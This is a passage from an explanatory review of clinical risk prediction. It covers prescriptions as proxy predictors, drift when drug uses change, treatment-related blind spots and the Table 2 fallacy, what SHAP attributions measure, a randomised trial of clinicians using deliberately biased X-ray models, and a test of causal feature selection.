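Specificity is the share of patients without the diagnosis who have no relevant prescription. For COPD, specificity was 85.7% and 3.9% of patients had the diagnosis, which gives the predictive value of 21% in the table. If COPD were twice as common and doctors prescribed in the same way, the predictive value would be 36%. A predictive value from general practice may therefore be wrong for a chest clinic.

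A drug that is a poor label for a disease can still be a useful predictor. Patients with a COPD prescription had a 21% chance of a COPD diagnosis, compared with 3.9% overall and 0.3% for patients without one. Many of these drugs also treat asthma, and how well a prescription predicted COPD differed greatly by age. Only 0.3% of patients aged 16 to 40 with such a prescription had a COPD diagnosis, compared with 34% of those over 70.

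The predictive value of dementia drugs rose from 67% in 2004–2009 to 93% in 2016–2020. This may reflect more complete recording of diagnoses rather than a change in whom doctors treated. Since 2004, family doctors had received payments tied to quality targets for certain diseases, including dementia in some years, which encouraged them to record the diagnosis. Some of the mismatch between prescriptions and diagnoses also came from diagnoses made before the three-year period. When Schnier and colleagues included these, the overall figure for dementia rose from 85% to 94%. Predictive values showed no general trend across the 18 conditions they studied.

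### Diabetes drugs with new uses

Diabetes drugs had the highest predictive value in the UK study, but most of the study's data predate a major change in how these drugs are used. SGLT2 inhibitors, which lower blood sugar by making the kidneys excrete sugar, entered the US market in 2013 as a treatment for type 2 diabetes. According to *Impact of SGLT2 Inhibitors on Mortality Across Different Populations*, the US regulator approved one of them, dapagliflozin, for heart failure in 2020 and for chronic kidney disease in 2021, in patients with or without diabetes.

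GLP-1 drugs, such as semaglutide, also began as diabetes treatments and are now widely used for weight loss. *Prescribing patterns of glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists in the Swedish capital region* (Fors, Forslund and colleagues, 2025) tracked this change in Stockholm. In 2019, 82% of new users had a recorded diagnosis of diabetes. By 2023, about 38% did, while 31% had obesity without diabetes and another 31% had neither diagnosis. The number of new users with diabetes roughly doubled, but the number without it rose from about 800 to 11,000.

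Some of these people may have had a diagnosis missing from the database, which did not cover certain private and online clinics. But the trend is similar elsewhere. The American College of Physicians (ACP, 2024) reports a falling share of users with diabetes in a study of 45 million American records from 2011 to 2023. In Australia, 90.5% of women aged 18 to 49 who first received a GLP-1 prescription in 2022 had no diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, according to *Incidence of GLP‐1 receptor agonist use by women of reproductive age*.

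More detailed drug data would only partly solve the problem. Sweden subsidises GLP-1 drugs only for type 2 diabetes, so a subsidised prescription should be a better sign of diabetes than an unsubsidised one. But the share of new subsidised users with neither diabetes nor obesity on record rose from 5.3% to 32.1%. In 2023, nearly half of new subsidised users had no diabetes diagnosis, including those with only obesity on record.

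The change has not reached every hospital. *Recorded Adoption of SGLT2 Inhibitors from 2022 to 2025* examined patients with heart failure at a public hospital in Jordan. Of the 561 who also had type 2 diabetes, 64 had a recorded SGLT2 prescription, compared with none of the 1,189 without it. Among these patients, a recorded prescription still always meant that the patient had diabetes. Insurance may be one reason for such a pattern. In *Barriers to prescribing and insurance approval of SGLT2 inhibitors for heart failure*, also from Jordan, 61.2% of doctors working for insurers classed the drugs as suitable only for diabetes. Requests classed this way had a rejection rate of 74.6%, compared with 28.1% when the reviewer recognised the heart failure indication.

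Researchers who use prescriptions to identify people with diabetes have begun to account for diabetes drugs that people without the disease also take. *Economic burden of type 2 diabetes management in France* (Guerci, Blanc‐Bisson and colleagues, 2026) took its definition of diabetes from an earlier study but excluded anyone identified only by an SGLT2 or GLP-1 drug. The exclusion affected just 2% of prescriptions in its 2021 and 2022 data. The share might be larger where more people without diabetes take the drugs, and French reimbursement claims would not show prescriptions that patients paid for themselves.

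*osdc* (Brødbæk, 2026) is open-source software that identifies people with diabetes in Danish national registers. According to its documentation on CRAN, an archive of software for the R programming language, it does not count GLP-1 drugs, dapagliflozin or empagliflozin as signs of diabetes. A person with diabetes whose only diabetes drug is one of these will therefore be missed unless another record identifies them.

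None of these studies measures how the new uses affect a risk model, so the effect has to be inferred. Suppose a calculator has no record of diabetes and uses GLP-1 prescriptions instead. Suppose also that 20% of people with diabetes and 8% of others have a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and that the drug has no effect on this risk. New users in Stockholm would then have had an average risk of 17.8% in 2019 and 12.6% in 2023. A calculator fitted to the 2019 patients would overestimate the average risk of the 2023 patients by about five percentage points.

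Overestimating new users' risks would raise the region's average prediction by only about 0.04 percentage points, because just 7.4 in every 1,000 inhabitants were new users in 2023. The error for users would be smaller if obesity had raised the risk of those without diabetes, or if the calculator's inputs included a fairly accurate diabetes diagnosis.

Developers still include these drugs in new models. *Predicting heart failure in asymptomatic diabetes* describes a model that uses SGLT2 or GLP-1 use as a predictor of lower risk. All its patients have diabetes, so drug use cannot be a sign of diabetes, but it may still reflect kidney function, access to care or the doctor's preferences. After adjustment for many such differences, the hazard ratio was 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 1.11), which is consistent with either a real benefit or none. The model's developers warn against interpreting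 the drug's weight as a treatment effect.

### The curse of knowing

A predictor can also weaken when staff learn that a model uses it. Suppose a risk score treats a missing cholesterol result as a sign of lower risk, an example of informative presence. Doctors who know this may start to order the test for different patients, and a missing result will then no longer indicate the same risk. Groenwold calls this "the curse of knowing". It creates a feedback loop, because the score changes the test-ordering habits that made the predictor useful.

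Groenwold's simulation, in which losing half the measurements improved the predictions, also shows how much accuracy a model can lose when measuring habits change. The recordable factor, X, and the unrecorded one, U, had values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome followed this formula:

Chance of the outcome = 1 / (1 + exp(5 − 3X − 5U))

A second formula determined whether X went unmeasured:

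Chance that X is missing = 1 / (1 + exp(−3 + 2X + 2U + 4XU))

About 34% of all patients had the outcome, but only about 20% of those with no measurement did. A logistic regression with a missingness indicator therefore assigned a risk of about 20% to everyone without a measurement. Groenwold then applied this model to 20,000 new patients under four different measuring habits, keeping the way the disease worked the same.

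| Who had X measured | C-statistic | Average error in predicted risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same kinds of patients as before | 0.699 | −0.4 |
| Everyone | 0.663 | +10.4 |
| A random half | 0.541 | −2.4 |
| Nobody | 0.500 | −15.1 |

The model treated a measurement as a sign that a doctor had been worried enough to test the patient, and a missing measurement as a sign that a doctor had considered the patient healthy. It therefore overestimated risk when everyone was measured and underestimated it when nobody was.

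With a random half measured, the model made both errors, +10.4 and −15.1, which nearly cancelled out to give the average of about −2.4 in the table. Anyone who checked only the average would have seen a small error, although the model could barely rank patients. Its average squared error was 0.234, slightly worse than the roughly 0.224 obtained by predicting 34% for everybody.

Multiple imputation without an indicator had a C-statistic of 0.622 under the original measurement habits and 0.663 when measurement became random. The second figure is probably too high, because it equals the result with no missing data and because the imputation, as in QRISK3's development, used outcomes that a clinic would not yet know.

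The simulation doesn't show how much real doctors would change their behaviour. Random testing is an extreme case, since doctors who know about a score will still have medical reasons for ordering a test. Testing habits can also change without anyone knowing about the score. A hospital that began to test every patient on admission would produce the results in the second row of the table.

Groenwold suggests that ordering habits are more likely to stay the same if software calculates the risk in the background and staff don't know the model's inputs. A score chart shows them the inputs. Hiding the inputs would help keep the proxy predictive, but it would also make it harder for a doctor to notice that a prediction depends on a proxy.

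### Detecting and repairing a broken link

In *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models*, Leung, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) distinguish covariate shift, in which the inputs change, for example because more patients take a drug, from concept drift, in which the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes. When a proxy loses its link to the underlying condition, that is concept drift, and checks on how often each input occurs may miss it.

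*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) measured covariate shift but not concept drift in a score that estimates the chance of hospital admission or death within 90 days for more than five million US veterans. The score's developers had fitted it to records from 2016. Between the 2016 and 2020 scores, the AUROC remained stable, but among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, the share who were admitted or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% to 14.3%.

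Nineteen inputs had changed considerably, most of them during the pandemic, including office visits, telehealth, hospital stays and laboratory results. Drugs and diagnoses had changed little. Kolla's team retrained the model without the inputs suspected of causing the drift, but this did not help.

Over the same period, the outcome became rarer, falling from 3.8% to 3.0% of veterans. If the score had continued to identify the same share of cases, the 18.3% would still have fallen to about 14.4%. This suggests that the rarer outcome accounts for nearly the whole decline, and that removing predictors could not have prevented it. Recalibration could correct the predicted risks, but the score ranks veterans by percentile, so a correction that preserved their order would leave the same people in the top tenth.

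A broken proxy can cause the reverse problem, in which the average is right but the ranking is wrong. This would happen if doctors at hospital A adopted hospital B's prescribing habits. Some checks would detect the change and others would not:

| Check | Before | After | Detects the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients taking the drug | 20% | 20% | No |
| Average risk, predicted and observed | 10% and 10% | 10% and 10% | No |
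| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Risk among takers, predicted and observed | 25% and 25% | 25% and 10% | Yes |
| Share of takers with the condition, from their charts | 80% | 20% | Yes |

The AUROC and calibration slope show the change so clearly only because the drug is the model's sole input. In a model with hundreds of inputs, one failed proxy might barely affect either measure. The last two checks would still work because they examine the patients who take the drug. However, a hospital that ran such a check on 400 predictors at the usual 5% significance threshold would expect about 20 false alarms. It could reduce these by concentrating on predictors likely to have changed, such as drugs with new approvals and tests that have become routine.

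Recalibrating hospital A's model to the average risk would change nothing, because the average is already right. Recalibrating the slope as well would give everyone a risk of 10%. That is the best possible answer when the drug is the only input, but in a larger model, recalibrating the slope would also weaken predictors that still worked.

Refitting can reduce the weight of the drug alone if the new data reflect the new habits. If hospital A refitted its model to the latest year, both groups would get a predicted risk of 10%. If it combined that year with four earlier years of the same size, takers would still get 22% and the others 7%. Using only recent data avoids the influence of the older years but leaves fewer outcomes to learn from, so the new weights are less certain. Refitting also doesn't reveal that a proxy has failed unless someone compares the old and new weights.

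Most of these methods require outcomes, so fully measuring the errors of a ten-year risk calculator might take up to ten years of follow-up. But researchers can check at once, from a sample of charts, whether people who take a drug still have the condition it once indicated. Guerci and colleagues changed their definition of diabetes without waiting for a model to fail, because they knew that the drugs had acquired other uses.

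## How clinicians read and act on a model's predictions

An accurate model can still lead a doctor to a bad decision if the doctor misinterprets its predictions. The doctor may mistake a predictor for a cause, for example by concluding from the Seattle calculator that allopurinol shortens lives. The doctor may also treat the predictor as a target for treatment, and stop the allopurinol in the hope of extending the patient's life. Or the doctor may assume that a prediction made under current care would hold under different care. Doctors could have made this mistake with the asthma rule and sent pneumonia patients with asthma home.

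These mistakes can occur separately. Old age causes many deaths, but no doctor can reverse it, so a predictor can be a cause without being a target for treatment. A doctor who looks only at the predicted risk can still withdraw care from a patient whose risk is low because of that care.

### What happens when a user unticks a drug

Developers train most prediction models on the records of patients, some of whom were already taking the treatment that the model is meant to help doctors choose. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, Annals of Internal Medicine, 2025) identifies three common ways of handling that treatment, each with its own "causal blind spots". Developers can include the treatment as a predictor, train the model only on people who took it (or only on people who didn't), or ignore it.

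PREDICT, a New Zealand model built from the records of more than 400,000 people, estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. One of its predictors is whether the patient takes a drug for high blood pressure. Van Geloven's team entered the details of a 75-year-old woman who smokes, takes such a drug and has a systolic pressure of 120 mmHg. The model estimated her risk at 15%. When the team changed the drug input to "no" and left everything else the same, the estimate fell to 11%.

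This is no reason for her to stop the drug. The model has no input for an earlier diagnosis of hypertension, so taking the drug can serve as a proxy for one. The drug also lowers her blood pressure, which makes that input misleading in the same way as uric acid in the Seattle calculator. The 11% applies to women whose pressure is 120 without treatment, and hers may never have been that low without the drug.

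Such errors can be large, as at Hospital A. Suppose again that the drug there halves the risk of everyone who takes it, so takers have a risk of 12.5% but would have a risk of 25% without it. Non-takers have a risk of 6.25%.

| How the model handles the drug | What the doctor wants to know | Model's answer | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a predictor | Risk of a current taker who stops | 6.25% | 25% |
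| Trained on non-takers only | Risk of a current taker who stops | 6.25% | 25% |
| Trained on takers only | Risk of a non-taker who starts | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| Ignored | Average risk if nobody took it | 7.5% | 10% |

Restricting the training data to non-takers gives the same wrong answer as including the drug, because non-takers are mostly people who never needed it.

Researchers often develop models using data only from patients who received the treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes of ECMO, in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. All 58 used data only from patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. Those models could be accurate for the kind of patient doctors already chose for ECMO but wrong for everyone else. EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart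 surgery, has the same limitation because its developers had no data on patients who didn't have surgery.

Selecting patients by illness can also make a harmful predictor look protective. In several models built only on people with heart conditions, obese patients had a lower risk of death than others. Obesity is a major cause of heart disease, so heart patients who are not obese are more likely to have some other cause, such as a dangerous gene. If that other cause is deadlier, obesity can predict a lower risk of death because obese patients are less likely to have the other cause, but gaining weight would not remove it.

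### Risk under current care

If developers ignore treatment altogether, the model predicts what will happen if doctors keep treating patients as they did in the training data. QRISK3's developers ignored statins that patients started during the ten years of follow-up, although British doctors use the score to decide who should start one. These doctors need to know the patient's risk without a statin, because a patient whose untreated risk is low doesn't need the drug, however well it works.

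Suppose that people with a certain profile have an 11% risk without a statin, and that half of them start one soon after the index date, which cuts their risk by a quarter. A model trained on their data would predict a risk of 9.6% for this profile. A doctor who offers statins at 10% or above would then not offer one to the next such patient, because earlier patients took the drug. If all doctors did this, the risk would rise back to 11%, and a model retrained on the new data would again predict a risk above the doctors' threshold. Van Geloven and colleagues call this the prediction paradox, in which using a model's predictions changes treatment and so makes the predictions wrong.

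A high predicted risk under current care is also hard to act on. It may suggest that the patient needs more aggressive treatment, but the model does not estimate what that treatment would achieve.

The paper recommends that developers state which treatment each prediction assumes, for example "the risk if this person does not start a statin". A model that gives such a risk for each treatment option makes what the researchers call predictions under interventions. To build one from ordinary records, developers need data on when patients started and stopped the treatment and why they received it, and must adjust for those reasons. The variables they adjust for do not have to be inputs to the model. For instance, PREDICT's developers could use an old diagnosis of hypertension when fitting the model without asking every user for it.

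Hospital A's records don't contain those reasons, so no adjustment could recover the 25%. A randomised trial avoids this problem, but trials are often small and exclude many of the patients doctors treat, and some participants stop taking the drug.

### The Table 2 fallacy

Doctors also see predictors in journal articles, which usually print a model's weights in their second table. In 2013, Westreich and Greenland described the "Table 2 fallacy", the mistake of reading every number in that table as the same kind of effect. It arises when researchers studying a single cause adjust for other variables to isolate its effect, then print the weights of those variables beside the weight of the cause.

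Suppose researchers want to know whether chronic lung disease makes COVID-19 more deadly, and they adjust for smoking. Suppose also that 10% of non-smokers and 30% of smokers have lung disease, and that the infection kills 1% of non-smokers without lung disease and 3% of those with it. Among smokers, the figures are 1.1% and 3.3%. The adjusted analysis would correctly show that lung disease triples the risk of death. It would also give a risk ratio of 1.1 for smoking, although smokers die at almost 1.5 times the rate of non-smokers (1.76% against 1.2%). The 1.1 leaves out the deaths that smoking causes by damaging the lungs, because the analysis compares smokers and non-smokers with the same lung health.

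Van Geloven and colleagues describe a 2020 model of COVID-19 deaths, fitted to the records of more than 17 million British adults, in which smokers appeared to have a lower risk than non-smokers. The model's inputs included respiratory diseases, which smoking can cause. Its developers warned against reading the weights as causes, but policymakers initially took the result as evidence that smoking protected people, and France nearly left smokers out of its shielding policies.

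Adjusting for lung disease would normally only hide the harm of smoking, so something else must make smoking look protective. One possibility is that non-smokers with lung disease tend to have more dangerous forms of it, which would be the same kind of error as in the heart patients.

In *Prediction or causality?*, Ramspek and colleagues examined 180 observational studies from the January 2018 issues of leading journals in six medical fields. They judged that 46 (26%, 95% confidence interval 19% to 33%) confused prediction with causation. The share was 38% among prediction studies and 22% among causal ones. The most common error in causal studies was choosing which variables to adjust for by how well they predicted the outcome. In prediction studies, it was treating predictors as causes, and many of the studies that did this suggested changing a predictor to improve the patient's outlook.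 One presented a dementia risk score and concluded that a high body mass index was protective.

None of the 30 studies from general medical journals had the problem, but 40% of those in one specialty did. A single reviewer made most of the judgements, so another reviewer might have reached somewhat different counts.

*Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature* (Romo, Barcellini and colleagues, 2025) found a much higher rate of conflation in a narrower field. Of 40 studies of drug-resistant tuberculosis that included HIV status, 32 (80%) mixed predictive and causal aims. Among the 30 studies with a predictive question or predictive methods, 15 interpreted predictors as causes and 19 proposed intervening on them, including five that had not interpreted them as causes. Among the seven studies with a causal question or method, six committed the Table 2 fallacy. The 80% may partly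 reflect unclear writing, since the reviewers could not tell what kind of research question 17 of the 40 studies had.

Both reviews count what researchers write rather than what doctors believe. Ramspek's paper cites one survey of readers, in which Zalpuri and colleagues showed 435 people at a blood transfusion conference a prediction model built by stepwise selection. Sixty percent accepted a causal interpretation of the model.

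### What a feature attribution measures

Models built from hundreds of trees or a neural network have no short table of weights to misread. Developers often supply a feature attribution instead, which Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, define as assigning "credit" to the inputs for a model's prediction. The best-known method is SHAP. It starts from the average prediction and adds the facts about one patient, one at a time, noting how much each changes the prediction. Because the order matters, it averages over every possible order. For input i, out of n inputs, the formula is

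φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S is any set of the other inputs, and v(S) is the model's average prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The results for all the inputs add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction.

Hospital A's original model has only one input, whether the patient takes the inert drug. The average prediction is 10% and the prediction for a patient who takes the drug is 25%, so SHAP assigns the drug +15 percentage points. This is a correct account of the model. But SHAP would also assign +15 points to the drug described earlier that really quadruples the risk, because the two models are identical. A doctor who sees the +15 can conclude that the prescription raised the estimate, but not that the drug raised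 the patient's risk, because SHAP uses no information that could show whether it did.

The figure also depends on what else is in the record. If a linear regression also includes hospital A's imperfect diagnosis code, the drug's SHAP value for a taker falls from 15 to about 8, even though the drug's effect on the patient hasn't changed. The figure depends on the comparison too, and would be zero if the calculation started from the average prediction for other takers.

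Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections*, point out that permutation importance, another popular method, measures something different. It shuffles one column at random and records how much worse the model performs. Shuffling the drug column at hospital A would lower the AUROC from 0.67 to about 0.5. This shows how much the model relies on the drug across all patients, but not whether the drug raised or lowered anyone's estimate. Sun's team found that many studies report "feature importance" without explaining what it measures.

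Attributions are still useful for finding proxies. A developer who sees that a nausea drug contributes heavily to a readmission score can ask which underlying risk factor the drug is a proxy for, which would be hard if the model gave only a percentage.

### Attributions to paperwork, orders and drugs

Dai, Li and Xiao (2026), in *Antibiotic-associated adverse events in bone and joint infections*, give an unusually clear example of a model that relies on how its records were produced. They used reports of suspected side effects sent to the US drug regulator, 9,072 of which concerned antibiotics for bone and joint infections. A gradient-boosted model with 38 inputs predicted which reports involved a death or a life-threatening event, with an AUROC of 0.82. Of the 20 inputs with the highest SHAP importance, five described the report rather than the patient's biology: its year, the number of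 reactions listed, whether it came from the United States, whether a physician sent it, and whether it named the antibiotic as the main suspect.

Dai and colleagues warn against interpreting these inputs causally, and they don't propose the model for clinical use. The year of a report clearly can't harm a patient, but other inputs in the same chart are harder to judge. Levofloxacin had the highest importance of any antibiotic, which could reflect its toxicity, the patients who receive it, or the way people report its side effects.

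The same study shows how badly an association can mislead when a drug treats the outcome. In the whole database, reports that mentioned vancomycin had about 23 times the odds of also mentioning *C. difficile*, a bowel infection. Vancomycin is a standard treatment for *C. difficile*, and at least 34% of the reports that mentioned both gave the infection as the reason for the prescription. Among patients treated for bone and joint infections, the odds ratio was only 1.29 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.97). These patients were prescribed drugs for more similar reasons, and the comparison was with other antibiotics, which can also lead to *C. difficile*.

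Surgical infection models contain many less obvious proxies. Sun and colleagues reviewed 77 studies with 98 models, some predicting future infections and others detecting existing ones. In the models that detect infections of any depth, 40 of the 83 most important features were postoperative orders, postoperative treatments or administrative codes. Some of these may record the staff's response to the infection itself. Such features are acceptable if a hospital only wants to count its infections, but ordering fewer wound cultures would not prevent infections. The reviewers warn that readers may mistake correlates for things they can usefully treat.

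Researchers who know that a predictor may not be a cause can still suggest treating it as one. In *Machine learning-based preoperative analytics for the prediction of anastomotic leakage*, Taha-Mehlitz, Wentzler and colleagues (2024) modelled leaks from the join after bowel surgery in 1,244 Swiss patients. They call it a "widespread misunderstanding" that importance measures can reveal causes, yet they suggest using the model to find high-risk patients and adjusting their modifiable risk factors where possible.

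Steroid use before surgery was one of the model's ten most important inputs. Of the 57 steroid users, 13 had a leak (23%), compared with about 8% of the others. Steroids can slow healing, but doctors also prescribe them for inflamed bowels, which may heal badly anyway. A surgeon can't tell from the importance figure of 0.057 how much of the excess is due to the drug, and so can't use it to decide whether to stop the steroids. Advising patients to stop smoking is more reasonable, because there is other evidence that smoking does harm.

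The word "effect" makes it easier to mistake a predictor for a cause. Yan's team used SHAP to improve a model that predicts falls among 245,614 people in Scotland, mainly by finding pairs of inputs whose interactions the model should include. This raised the C-statistic slightly, from 0.805 to 0.815, and is a sound use of the method. But when the attributions for antipsychotic drugs and stroke differed between younger and older patients, the researchers wrote that age modifies the "effects" of these factors on the risk of falling. Statisticians often use the word for any pattern in a model. A doctor could reasonably take it to mean that antipsychotics cause more falls at one age than at another, which the attributions don't establish.

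### A randomised test of image explanations

Regulators have encouraged developers to explain their models' predictions so that clinicians can catch mistakes. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether such explanations help clinicians do this. They recruited hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states between April 2022 and January 2023. Of these, 457 were randomised and completed at least one case, and their median age was 34.

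Each case described a real patient hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or COPD was the cause. They saw two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to also see an explanation with each prediction, a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used. The other 231 saw the predictions without explanations.

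In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a biased model that gave anyone aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted features such as low bone density, which indicate age but not pneumonia. A second model always predicted heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, according to a copy of the trial's registration at Syfrah. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that this model's heatmaps highlighted body fat. A third model was biased about COPD. An attentive clinician could therefore have noticed from the heatmaps that a model was relying on the wrong features.

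The clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate without AI (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table shows their accuracy with each kind of help and the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Predictions only | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 76% (+2.9, interval 0.5 to 5.2) | 77% (+4.4, interval 2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 62% (−11.3, interval −15.5 to −7.2) | 64% (−9.1, interval −13.2 to −4.9) |

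The biased models harmed clinicians' performance much more than the standard model helped it. Judging by these averages, if a model without heatmaps were biased in this way for more than about a fifth of patients, clinicians would do better without it. The true harm for the affected diagnosis may be larger than the table suggests, because the biased models gave standard predictions for the other two diagnoses.

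The heatmaps did not reliably reduce the harm from a biased model. Clinicians who saw them were 2.3 percentage points more accurate with such a model than those who did not, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps could have slightly increased the harm or prevented more than half of it. Even at the upper end of the interval, clinicians would have been less accurate than with no AI.

A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction, but not why. To detect the age bias, a clinician had to notice the highlighted bones, work out that bones reveal age, and realise that the model was using age instead of evidence from the lungs. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. Many participants may also not have been looking for such a bias. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*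 reports that 66.7% of them did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics.

The results are good evidence that clinicians follow a wrong model even when its explanation contains a clue, but only indirect evidence about how they read a risk score, because the experiment tested biased diagnostic aids rather than drug proxies. The clinicians diagnosed patients and did not have to predict what would happen if a patient stopped a drug. The researchers designed the biased models to give wrong answers, whereas a model with a proxy predictor can be right about nearly every patient and mislead only someone who acts on the proxy. A chart that names allopurinol is also easier to understand than a heatmap of bones, and that clarity might help a doctor recognise the proxy or might make the drug look more like a cause.

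### What other experiments have measured

Explanations can fail to improve clinicians' accuracy even when the model's predictions do. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the heatmap raised it to 88.5%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

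*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reported a more favourable result, but the experiment included only cases where the advice was correct. An explanation that makes people more willing to follow advice will raise accuracy in such cases, but could lower it when the advice is wrong.

Other studies measure whether people like or trust an explanation. In one covered by the 2026 review, 118 participants who were not medical experts understood and trusted explanations more when these showed how an image would have to change to get a different prediction. In another, 97 clinicians rated heatmaps as understandable and trustworthy, but the survey did not test whether the heatmaps improved their decisions. Given Jabbour's results, a high trust rating is not clearly a good sign.

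There is little direct evidence on whether clinicians read attributions as causes. These experiments measured accuracy, understanding, trust and satisfaction, and a doctor can score high on all four while believing that stopping a drug would lower the patient's risk. A simple experiment could test this directly. Researchers could show doctors a patient's predicted risk, with +15 points attributed to a drug, and ask what the risk would be if the patient stopped taking it. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, could also read a sentence explaining that the drug may stand for an illness missing from the record. Comparing the two groups' answers would show whether the warning works.

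## Choosing predictors: causal features, known risk factors or everything available

Developers can also choose predictors with these problems in mind, most obviously by using only causes of the outcome. The usual reason, given in the survey *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (2024), is that causal features tend to stay stable from one setting to another. But in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this approach on 16 prediction tasks and found that models using every available input did better in both new and familiar populations.

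### Why a model built on causes should transfer

As in van Amsterdam's heart attack example, a model that uses only causes can keep its weights in a new population if each cause has the same effect there. The weight for the drug at hospital A may not hold elsewhere, because the drug's link to the outcome depends on which patients the doctors there treat with it.

Nastl and Hardt set out the formal version of this argument. Suppose X contains all the direct causes of an outcome Y, and a model with weights θ makes the prediction f(X; θ). The causal weights are then the ones that minimise

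max over Q of E_Q[ loss(Y, f(X; θ)) ]

Here E_Q is the average error in a population Q. The maximum covers every population that could result from changing the inputs, however extremely, without changing the mechanism that produces Y. The causal model has the smallest worst-case error across these populations. It need not be the most accurate model in any particular population, and a hospital that resembles the first may be far from the worst case.

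The guarantee also holds only if the record contains every direct cause, the mechanism is the same in both places, and the populations differ only in their inputs. Hospital A's record does not contain every direct cause. If its developers drop the drug, they have no predictors left and must predict a 10% risk for everyone.

They have a choice if the record contains the imperfect diagnosis code described earlier. The table compares two models fitted at hospital A, one using the code alone and the other using the code and the drug. The other hospitals have the same kinds of patients and equally accurate codes, and differ from A only in prescribing.

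| Patients taking the drug, with and without the condition | Average squared error, code only | Average squared error, code and drug |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 5% (hospital A) | 0.0833 | 0.0822 |
| 65% and 8.75% | 0.0833 | 0.0830 |
| 50% and 12.5% | 0.0833 | 0.0838 |
| 20% and 20% (hospital B) | 0.0833 | 0.0853 |

Including the drug as a predictor still improves predictions after a small change in prescribing, and the two models perform equally well when about 60% of patients with the condition and 10% of the others take it. At hospital B, including the drug worsens predictions by nearly twice as much as it improved them at hospital A. Both models have an AUROC of 0.69 at hospital B because the drug worsens calibration, which the AUROC does not measure.

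### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt used public datasets on health, income, employment, education, voting and social benefits. For each task they trained models on one population and tested them both on new people from that population and on a different one. Eight of the tasks concern health:

| Outcome | Records | All inputs | Arguably causal | Causal | Trained on | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
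| Diabetes | 1,444,176 | 25 | 17 | 4 | White people | Other races |
| High blood pressure | 846,761 | 18 | 14 | 5 | Normal weight or underweight | Overweight or obese |
| Over 3 days in intensive care | 23,944 | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | Other insurance | Medicare |
| Death in hospital | 23,944 | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | Other insurance | Medicare |
| Readmission within 30 days | 99,493 | 46 | 42 | 5 | Other admission routes | Emergency room |
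| High blood lead in children | 27,499 | 7 | 6 | 5 | Higher incomes | Near or below the poverty line |
| Sepsis within 6 hours | 1,552,210 | 40 | 39 | 5 | First 47 hours in intensive care | Later hours |
| High use of health care | 28,512 | 218 | 129 | 20 | Public insurance | Private insurance |

An input counted as causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to affect it. For diabetes, the causal inputs were education, sex, marital status and having ever smoked 100 cigarettes. A wider "arguably causal" group added inputs with a plausible effect, such as weight, diet and exercise, even though people also change these after a diagnosis. Inputs that diabetes probably affects, such as high blood pressure and stroke, counted as anti-causal.

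The researchers trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison, using up to 23 methods for each set of inputs. In all 16 tasks, the models with every input were the most accurate in both populations, within the margins of error. The models with arguably causal inputs came second, and those with only causal inputs came last. In seven tasks, the models with every input also lost less accuracy between populations than the causal models did, by a clear margin. The causal models lost less only when predicting hospital deaths, because they predicted the more common outcome for everybody.

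Five tasks had anti-causal inputs, meaning effects of the outcome. In all five, adding these to the causal inputs improved accuracy in the new population. Models using the anti-causal inputs alone did no better than a constant guess in the original population, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new one. Five methods designed to find stable causal relationships did no better than ordinary methods given the arguably causal inputs.

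These results are strong evidence against dropping inputs merely because they aren't causes. They are much weaker evidence about proxies that depend on local habits, because in none of the eight health tasks was a model tested at a different hospital or in a later year. The intensive-care data came from one Boston hospital, where the same doctors treated patients with Medicare and patients with other insurance, so a prescription or a test order probably meant much the same for both groups.

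The paper's appendix reports that, in the sepsis task, removing the column that identifies the hospital noticeably reduced accuracy in the new population. The researchers suggest this is because hospitals serve patients with different risks of sepsis. The column could help because the task applied the model to later hours of a stay, but it would not help at a hospital that was not in the data.

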